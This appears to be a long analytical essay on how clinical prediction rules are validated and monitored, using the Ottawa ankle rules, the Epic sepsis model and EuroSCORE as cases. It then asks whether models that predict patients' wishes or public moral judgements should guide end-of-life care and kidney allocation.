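Monitoring after launch has to cover more than agreement and accuracy. A hospital would want to know which types of patient the model favours or disadvantages, how patients fare afterwards, including those it turned down, and how often staff override its advice. The hospital should also track the model's inputs. If the share of patients reporting heavy drinking halves in the month after the rule becomes public, the most likely explanation is that patients have changed what they say. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend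 recording how consistently clinicians follow a model, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a fall in its accuracy comes from bad predictions or from successful treatment.

Comparing outcomes before and after launch can still mislead, as van Amsterdam and colleagues warn, because other policies change at the same time and survival may have been improving anyway. They prefer a trial in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model. For a model of moral choices, such a trial would also provide judgements that the model had not shaped, from the caregivers without access.

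## What does medicine ask of a prediction rule before it guides care?

Medical researchers developed a sequence of stages for clinical prediction rules, which combine facts about a patient, such as symptoms and test results, to estimate what is wrong or what will happen next. The last stage is a trial that gives the rule to some caregivers and not to others. Formulas often beat clinicians on average, but a hospital can't tell from that whether a particular rule is safe to use on its own patients.

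### Four stages

Researchers derive a prediction rule by recording the possible predictors and the outcome for a group of patients, then fitting a rule to those data. Internal validation tests the rule on held-out patients from the same population. External validation tests the finished rule on patients from another place or a later time. Wallace (2011), in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)*, calls a validation narrow if conditions resemble those of the original study and broad if it covers several settings or populations. Finally, an impact analysis compares what happens when doctors use the rule with what happens when they don't. Wallace proposes doing this with a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole hospitals or practices at random. Randomising individual patients would make the comparison less clear, because doctors who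 have learned the rule can't forget it when they treat patients in the control group.

| Stage | Clinical rule | Kidney model |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Fit the rule to patients with known outcomes | Fit the weights to survey answers |
| Internal validation | Predict outcomes of patients kept back | Predict answers kept back |
| External validation | Predict outcomes at other hospitals, or in later years | Predict other people's judgements of other patients |
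| Impact analysis | Compare care with and without the rule | Compare allocation with and without the model |

McGinn, Guyatt and Wyer (2000), in the series *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, sort rules into levels by how much of this evidence they have. The lowest level is for rules that researchers have only derived, or have tested only on held-out data from the same dataset. A rule at level 1, the highest, has worked in a new clinical setting and has changed what doctors do for the better. On this scale, the held-out accuracies of the Moral Machine and kidney models are evidence of the lowest level.

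Reilly and Evans, in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006), stress the last stage, without which doctors cannot know whether using a rule helps or harms their patients. Very few rules had reached it. Even an accurate rule may do no good if doctors ignore it or already know what it predicts. They also distinguish a prediction rule, which gives a probability, from a decision rule, which recommends an action. To turn a probability into a recommendation, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

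### The Ottawa ankle rules

Emergency departments used to X-ray almost everyone who came in with an injured ankle, and about 85% of the X-rays showed no fracture. Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa looked for a quick examination that would identify the patients who could safely skip the X-ray. *Implementation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in France* (1997) gives their rule for patients with pain around the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle. These patients need an X-ray if the back edge or tip of either knob is tender, or if they were unable to put weight on the foot both just after the injury and in the emergency department. A similar rule covers the foot.

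The most important property of a rule for deciding who needs an ankle X-ray is its sensitivity, the share of real fractures that it sends for an X-ray. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) tested a set of such rules on 1,032 adults at two university hospitals, refined them, and tested the refined version on another 453. The refined rules caught every fracture in the second group and could have avoided about a third of the X-rays.

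The team then measured what doctors did with the rules. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) compared 2,342 patients at a hospital that adopted the rules and one that did not, in the five months before and after the change. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the first hospital and rose at the second. The rules detected all 74 ankle fractures and all 19 midfoot fractures. Patients spent less time waiting and were no less satisfied.

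A rule that caught all 74 fractures in one study could still miss some in other patients. A rule that misses one fracture in 20 would have about a 2% chance of catching all 74, and the study's confidence interval for sensitivity accordingly runs from 95% to 100%. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995) then introduced the rules at eight teaching and community hospitals, in places with populations from 10,000 to 3 million. The trial covered 12,777 adults, and X-ray use fell by about a quarter.

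Teams that had not helped develop the Ottawa Ankle Rules also tested them. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, applied the rules to 200 patients in Tehran, and the rules detected all 37 fractures. Their specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom they would spare an X-ray, was only 40.5%. If each fracture belonged to a different patient, the rules classified 37 + 66 = 103 of the 200 patients correctly (about 52%). A rule that X-rayed nobody would have been right about 82% of the patients but missed every fracture. Researchers usually score moral models by the share of cases they get right, a measure that would wrongly rank this rule above the Ottawa rules.

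Clinicians do not automatically follow even these rules. *A multifaceted strategy for implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* describes two emergency departments where, years after the research, there was still a gap between what staff knew and what they did. A special X-ray request form helped, but some groups of clinicians were less willing or able to change than others.

### The Epic sepsis model

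Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released a model that repeatedly scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model against 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or two-thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, so a doctor who responded to every alert would have examined about eight patients to find one case.

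Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why Epic's tool performed worse than the company reported. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use.

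*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later tested how much the model depended on the doctors, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge included, and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the study also excluded scores that came after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment. Part of the drop may be because the model had less information that early in a stay, but that is when a warning would be useful.

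A kidney model fitted to a committee's past decisions could fail in the same way. If its inputs included a test that doctors order only for patients they already expect to choose, it would predict the committee's decisions very well but be useless before the doctors had decided.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same sites, and this time the improvement matched what Epic reported. But when the researchers set the alerts to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that 60% was 14 at one site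 and 37 at another, so a cut-off borrowed from another hospital could be badly wrong. The study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Schizophrenia models that stayed in their own trial

Epic's first model had a badly chosen target. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, but their models still did not generalize. They had data on 1,513 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, all of which measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks. They tried to predict whose schizophrenia would be in remission at that point, using up to 217 facts recorded at the start of treatment.

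They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of remissions and of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Random guessing scores 0.50 on average.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same patients used for fitting | 0.72 |
| Patients kept back from the same trial | 0.60 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 |
| Patients in one trial, after fitting to the other four | 0.54 |

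Only three of the 20 tests that applied a model from one trial to another did significantly better than chance. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have recorded the right facts, or that outcomes may depend heavily on context.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, proposed the simpler explanation that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. They used 33 predictors and data from 18 trials. Their combined model reached 0.60 when trained on 384 patients and 0.63 when trained on 4,384. The version trained on 4,384 patients reached 0.68 on three further trials not used in the fitting. When they added 184 columns of random numbers to the 33 real predictors, one type of model fell from 0.58 to 0.54, about the same as Chekroud's.

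This makes the result less bleak, though it does not settle the cause. Chekroud's results for that type of model fell within the range that Hieronymus and colleagues would expect with or without the useless predictors. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* reports that another team's models also held up when moved between 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.64 to 0.66. So some predictive accuracy carries over, at a modest level. The 0.72 alone could not have shown how much would carry over, and the 0.60 from held-out patients was also too optimistic.

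### Ranking, probabilities and consequences

AUC measures discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to the patients who turn out to have the condition. A model can do this well even if all its probabilities are wrong. For example, halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. Researchers therefore have to check calibration separately.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, continued to rank patients well by risk even as its predicted death rates became far too high. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its record over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.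 A surgeon who used it in 2011 to tell patients their chances would have overstated the risk and needlessly frightened many of them.

Calibration matters for a moral model too. If it predicts that 90% of the public would choose patient A when the true figure is 65%, a doctor will treat a disputed case as settled. Researchers can test calibration by asking new people to choose a patient from each of the same pairs.

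Neither measure shows whether acting on a rule does more good than harm. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit $B$, and treating one who doesn't causes a harm $H$. Let $p$ be the risk at which a doctor would be undecided about treating. At that point the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

$$pB = (1-p)H, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A doctor who would start treating at a risk of 10% is in effect accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to subtract the false alarms from the cases found:

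$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a rule flags 80 patients with the disease and 200 without it among 1,000, and $p$ is 0.1, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.111, or about 0.058. That is as good as finding 58 cases with no false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 have the disease, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.111, which is zero, the same as treating nobody. If the treatment had worse side effects, so that doctors would act only at a risk of 30% or more, the same 80 and 200 patients would give a net benefit of about −0.006, slightly worse than treating nobody.

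The same formula applies to the Michigan sepsis figures, where about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, as did about 5% of those without. A doctor who would act at a risk below 5% should check everybody, and one who would act only above 12% should ignore the alerts. The alerts improve on both crude policies only for doctors whose threshold is between those two figures, and doctors also have their own judgement to go on.

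A calculation like this takes little work because it needs only existing records. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models*, a review of prediction rules for a lung disease of premature babies, suggests using it to screen rules before an impact study. The reviewers found 53 models but could test only six on their own patients.

### Why no model is ever simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues object to calling a prediction model "validated" because the word suggests a permanent property. They give three reasons why good results in one place may not hold in another.

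A model's performance can vary between groups of patients. A model that predicted deaths from Covid-19 in hospital had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new group, its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89.

Measurements also differ. One model predicted hip fractures from X-ray images with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips from similar patients, and to 0.52 when they also matched details such as the scanner and how urgently the X-ray was ordered. The model had apparently learned much more about how the hospital handled its patients than about their hips.

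And both change over time, as EuroSCORE shows, sometimes because the model itself has changed how doctors treat patients.

Van Calster and colleagues would record where, when and how well a model has worked instead of calling it "validated". They recommend testing a model locally before using it, then monitoring and updating it. They also question journals that require one external validation with every new model, since researchers may pick a setting that makes the model look good. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use.

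Two sets of guidelines turn these concerns into checklists. Under TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, researchers should report where their data came from, how they defined and measured the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how the model performed, including its calibration and any differences between groups of patients. They should also describe the model in enough detail for others to test it, and explain how patients and the public were involved. These requirements concern reporting, so a bad model can meet all of them if its developers describe it honestly.

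PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps reviewers judge prediction model studies. Reviewers assess the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, asking, for example, whether doctors would have each predictor available when they use the model. Reviews of this kind are often harsh. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for an infection that affects dialysis patients, found none that had undergone prospective validation or an impact assessment.

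Someone could already fill in most of a TRIPOD+AI form for the kidney surveys. The outcome entry would be awkward, because the outcome is which of two descriptions a participant clicked on rather than what happened to a patient.

### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

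But at the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The health system had been spending less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally sick, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. The software correctly predicted that this would continue, so it ranked them as less in need. Obermeyer's team calculated that closing the gap in illness would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

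External validation against costs would not have revealed this problem, because the predictions of cost were good everywhere the team looked. The team found it because they also had records of the patients' health. Clicks in a moral survey stand in for considered moral judgement much as cost stood in for need, and researchers need a second measurement to find out how well the clicks reflect that judgement.

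### What could stand in for the missing outcome?

The net benefit formula separates facts from values. True and false positives are counts that anyone can check, while $p$ expresses how much one kind of mistake matters compared with another. A kidney model's weights resemble $p$, and counting patients cannot show that they are correct, however many hospitals take part in the testing. This is the main weakness in the analogy with clinical rules.

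Doctors' opinions also shape many medical outcomes, so the contrast with moral choices is less sharp than it looks. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so they could not count a patient whom nobody treated, and the alerts may have influenced the orders. Still, a patient with untreated sepsis gets worse in ways that others can observe. When a patient misses out on a donor kidney because of a moral weight in the model, observing the patient afterward does not show whether that weight was mistaken.

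There are at least four possible substitutes, and they catch different mistakes.

Researchers can ask the same people to judge some of the pairs again with more time, more information and the arguments on each side. Suppose a model matches 80 of someone's 100 quick answers, and on reflection she changes 15 of them. If the model predicted her new answer in 10 of those 15 cases, it matches 85 of her considered answers. If it predicted only two, it matches 69. Both models score 80% on the original survey, but the second repeats 13 of her 15 hasty mistakes and the first repeats only five. This is probably the most useful test that is not yet routine. Researchers have to vary the order of the arguments, and the test cannot reveal a prejudice that survives reflection.

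An informed panel of transplant doctors, patients and ethicists, for example, could judge a sample of cases together. Medical researchers often rely on experts in this way when no definitive test exists, but the experts often disagree. Van Calster and colleagues mention seven radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and were unanimous on only 52. A second panel should therefore judge the same cases separately. If the two panels agree on 78% of cases, a model that agrees with the first panel on 76% is doing nearly as well as another panel would. If the panels agree on 95%, the same model is missing something that informed people can see. Neither panel should know the model's answers beforehand.

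People whom the model will affect can also review it, and they are especially good at spotting a wrong target. A patient who had put off seeing a doctor because of the expense could have told the designers of the cost software that low spending does not mean good health. Someone on dialysis might point out that a recorded waiting time starts late for people whose doctors were slow to refer them. But these reviewers also have their own interests. Heavy drinkers may object to a penalty for drinking whether or not it is fair, and patients who would benefit from it may keep quiet. Their objections are best treated as leads to investigate, since the number of reviewers who approve would mostly depend on who took part.

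The fourth substitute, agreement on clear cases, is closest to how Stiell's team tested the ankle rules. Reviewers collect pairs on which almost everyone agrees even after discussion, such as two patients who differ only in that the transplant would give one 20 more years of life and the other only one. The model must get every pair right. A model that failed on 1% of such pairs would have only a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a perfect score on 300 is fairly strong evidence that a model rarely fails on cases of that kind.

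A model's agreement with people on clear cases is no evidence that it will agree with them on controversial ones. The language models that agreed with the public on clear kidney pairs often sided with the minority on controversial pairs. Judges can also share a bias, as they did at St George's, so people outside the group whose choices trained the model should judge at least some of the cases.

Passing all four tests would be stronger evidence than passing any one of them, because haste, a badly chosen panel and self-interest are unlikely to produce the same error. But the participants all live in the same society and may share its blind spots, so the model still has to meet outside standards such as discrimination law.

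A hospital could run an impact trial even without a moral criterion. It could compare panels with and without the model and record how many years patients live after a transplant, how long different groups wait, how often a panel reverses itself and how many decisions patients appeal. But the results would be hard to interpret. If the panels with the model gained 3% more years of life but left patients over 60 waiting four months longer, people who disagreed about the weights beforehand would disagree about whether the trial had succeeded.

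Stiell's team did not have to settle what counted as a failure, since nobody wants a missed fracture. Before a kidney trial starts, all sides would need to agree on a written list of results that count as failures. The list would include a wasted kidney, a patient who lost a place because of a typing error, and a decision that the panel itself rejected a month later.

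## If the model predicts people correctly, should it decide?

Even if a kidney model passed all four tests and predicted people's considered judgements almost perfectly, the hospital would still have to explain why those judgements should decide who gets a kidney. Such an explanation already exists for medical decisions on behalf of patients who can no longer speak for themselves and have left no instructions. Families and doctors try to do what the patient would have chosen, so most of their task is predicting that choice.

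### Deciding for a patient who cannot speak

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. She survived, but the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. Her husband and parents disagreed strongly about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue. Under the usual ethical standard, called substituted judgement, they should try to work out what she would have decided, rather than go by what they want for her or even what they think is best for her.

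Relatives often mispredict what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies that put 151 imaginary scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and the surrogates who would decide for them. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Doctors were even less accurate. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%.

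Some of this accuracy comes from people wanting the same things. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered imaginary strokes, and in one scenario they agreed 96% of the time about a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted that 97.5% would. If the surrogates had distributed the same predictions at random, they would still have been right in 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of cases. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement they used:

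$$\kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

Five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them.

In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well, yet 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. On life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery, 81% gave the right answer, 8% were wrong and the rest did not know. About 95% of the sample would refuse such treatment, so a rule that predicted refusal for everyone would have been considerably more accurate than the partners, but wrong about every person who wanted to be kept alive.

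### Replacing the guess with a model

Shalowitz and colleagues tried a slightly better rule. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it did about as well as the people who knew the patient best. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than average, and some described the chances so vaguely that the researchers had to decide how the rule applied.

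In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to improve on this. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, large surveys would record people's age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, along with the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely have chosen.

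Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using answers from 1,811 participants in a Swiss survey. They fitted one model to demographic facts, another to information likely to appear in medical records, and a third to richer data about personal preferences. All three predicted wishes about resuscitation better than people's partners did, and the best was 70.6% accurate on held-out data. In Meier and colleagues' sample, from the same survey programme, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar in Starke's sample, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been about 63% accurate, so using personal information improved the best model's accuracy by only about seven percentage points.

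In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a more ambitious version, a language model tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records or interviews. They have not yet tested a complete prototype. Their case for its accuracy rests partly on a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind simulated 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

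Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% in the study is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have correctly predicted 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, which is the usual figure for surrogates. The two results are hard to compare anyway, because a survey question with five possible answers is harder to guess than a yes-or-no question about treatment.

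Nobody can check a model's predictions on patients who can no longer say what they want. Many of them die or never recover, and those who do recover may have different preferences by then. Researchers therefore test models by asking people who can still answer what they would want in an imagined illness. These answers can change too, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

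Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised model is the wrong tool even if it works. If S had once written to a friend about life support, her family should read the message itself, with its date and context, because tuning a model on it loses information such as whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model's output will look personal but reflect what people in general say. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word. This seems right where a clear statement exists. But some patients may have left fifty weak clues and no statement, and a model might combine those clues better than a tired family could.

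### Would she have wanted a prediction?

Critics of the original predictor object that it fails to respect the patient as an individual. If 90% of people like S would refuse treatment, a model based on group averages would predict refusal for all of them, including the 10% who would have wanted to live. Surrogates make mistakes too, but a relative might know that S was one of the 10%. The personalised version answers this objection only to the extent that it uses S's own views.

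Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, raised a related objection to the personalised model. They argued that respecting patients requires understanding the reasons for their preferences, which comes from knowing them. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know that a patient would refuse treatment if he were in a coma, even if nobody knows why. A language model could also offer reasons, for example by citing an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Language models can invent such evidence, so someone would have to check that the email exists. They would also have to check that it contributed to the prediction.

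It is also unclear what such a model should predict. A BMJ blog post describes a team of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists who tried to build one for resuscitation decisions. They could not easily say whether to train it on the instructions in patients' files or on the instructions the patients would have wanted there. Earp and colleagues give the example of a patient so afraid of needles that he would refuse a drip he needs. They agree with a critic, Schwan, that doctors should follow the patient's deeper values and give him the drip. A model that accurately predicted his choice would therefore lead doctors to withhold the drip when they should give it, and a test that compared predictions with his stated choices would count a prediction in favour of the drip as an error.

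A similar problem affects models built on hospital records. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in America are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model could learn this difference perfectly without distinguishing a patient who wants every treatment from one who feared that signing the form would mean worse care.

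*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* says that most patients want their loved ones to decide for them. The size of this majority is uncertain. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and got 54%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 90%. The estimate rose to 71% without one study that had found only 2%. If S would rather have had her husband decide, even at the risk of a mistake, overruling him with an accurate prediction about feeding would still go against her wish about who decides.

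In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, husbands and wives agreed that their partner's wishes should be respected but could not entirely put their own aside. A prediction of the partner's wishes might help them notice this, and might relieve someone who dreads making the decision alone. It might also make a grieving husband feel that he has to prove a computer wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the model optional and leave responsibility with the family and medical team. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested letting people state in advance whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide, which would settle the matter for those who do so.

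### From "people would choose A" to "A should get the kidney"

Even in S's case, a prediction alone does not imply what anyone should do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into a factual question and a moral claim. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. S would have chosen to stop the feeding.
2. When patients cannot decide, doctors ought to do what they would have chosen.
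3. Therefore, doctors ought to stop the feeding.

The philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Here the second premise is that explanation. People may dispute it, as the example of the man with the fear of needles shows, but it has an obvious basis in a patient's right to decide what happens to her own body.

The corresponding argument for a kidney is:

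1. Most people would choose patient A.
2. A hospital ought to give a kidney to the patient most people would choose.
3. Therefore, the hospital ought to give the kidney to A.

A better model makes the first premise more certain but the second no less doubtful. The public has no right over patient B's treatment comparable to S's right over her own. The second premise would also have the unacceptable consequence that a hospital must follow a prejudice whenever most people share it, just as the program at St George's copied its selectors' prejudice.

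In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to using the Moral Machine to test whether software behaves ethically. A model that calls a photograph of a cat a dog is wrong, whatever its users would prefer, but trolley problems do not come with correct answers. A survey about runaway cars records only which outcome people say they prefer, which LaCroix calls a sociological fact used in place of a moral one.

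### Public judgement as evidence

A defender of the kidney model can give up the second premise and make the weaker claim that considered public judgement is evidence about what is right. Condorcet showed how strong such evidence could be. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and each of 101 people has a 60% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. People who grew up with the same prejudices also don't judge independently, so asking a million of them may add little to asking a hundred.

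The theorem therefore gives a reason to consult the public only where there are grounds to think that people judge the matter fairly well. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) offers a way to look for such grounds. In reflective equilibrium, philosophers adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The collective version treats survey results as one input to a deliberation, alongside people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. Public attitudes have more influence where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus.

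Savulescu and colleagues use the Moral Machine as their example and argue that its results should neither dictate policy nor be ignored. Some public preferences can shape the rules for self-driving cars, while policymakers can set others aside if they state their reasons. Several moral theories support a preference for saving more lives, for instance, while a preference for saving people of high social status conflicts with the principle that lives matter equally. A designer who followed this method would fit a model to the survey, examine each weight, and remove some of them, deliberately accepting a worse fit to the survey.

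Others defend public judgement as a source of legitimacy, whether or not it is likely to be correct. People accept election results they think are mistaken because everyone had a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues had something similar in mind when they proposed combining models of individual people by voting. But a fitted model does not automatically have this authority, just as a perfect opinion poll does not put anyone in office. Voters know what they are voting on and can campaign, change their minds and vote again, whereas people who played a game about cars never agreed to let their answers govern traffic. The voting proposal is more convincing for the Pittsburgh food charity, where the people being modelled knew what the system was for and would live with the result.

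### Whose judgement, and how to combine it

The kidney survey asked members of the public, but patients and surgeons could also claim a right to be consulted. Suppose 60% of the public would favour the younger of two patients, but only 30% of people waiting for a kidney would. If every person's view has equal weight, the younger patient gets the kidney, because the public far outnumbers those waiting. If the two groups have equal weight, support for the younger patient falls to 45% and the older one gets it. Both procedures use the same predictions, and making those predictions more accurate would not show which procedure is fair.

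Disagreement can also leave no majority choice at all. Here three panel members rank three patients:

| Panel member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three panel members prefer patient A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, a possibility Condorcet also discovered. If the panel first votes between A and B and then compares the winner with C, C gets the kidney. If it starts with B and C, A gets it. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the patient.

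A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three patients the same score, because each wins three of the six votes that involve them. It would predict an even split on every pair, although each pair divides two to one, and a designer might wrongly conclude that the panel was indifferent. Such circles may be uncommon. If three people ranked three patients at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a circle, and people who share some values will usually produce fewer.

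Averaging everyone's fitted weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, always produces an order, but it gives more weight to people who answer more consistently. In a logistic model, a gap of 1 between two patients' scores means that someone picks the higher one 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Suppose the first two members' models give the patients scores of 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference. If the third member's scores are also 2, 1 and 0, the totals are tied. If she answers more consistently, so that her scores are 6, 3 and 0, the totals are 5 for A, 3 for B and 7 for C, and her favourite wins. Yet she may care no more than the others do and may just have answered more carefully. Rescaling the scores would remove this advantage, but then a person with hardly any preference would count as much as one with a firm view.

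Majorities can also contradict themselves about reasons. Suppose a panel agrees to lower a patient's priority only if he was responsible for his illness and responsibility ought to count:

| Panel member | Was he responsible? | Should responsibility count? | Lower his priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model fitted to the verdicts would leave his priority unchanged, and one fitted to the answers about reasons would lower it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) cites List and Pettit's work on this kind of inconsistency as one reason not to treat a community's combined judgements as the truth a model should match.

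### Are correct verdicts enough?

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one judged the models by their verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard such as the answers of online workers. Only ten asked whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within the range that sensible people might accept. About half collected the models' justifications, but none checked whether a justification had produced the verdict.

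Because reasonable people disagree about most difficult moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues would hold a model to the standard that people apply to one another. It should reach verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. A kidney model that disagreed with the majority on many close calls could still meet this standard, while one that matched the majority nearly every time could fail if its few errors were absurd.

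In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues make a related distinction between moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a co-author, explains in *UAB Reporter* (2026) that language models have in effect memorised the moral questions experts devised for people, along with the commentary on them. The team therefore wants new questions that vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to a spouse, for example, is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

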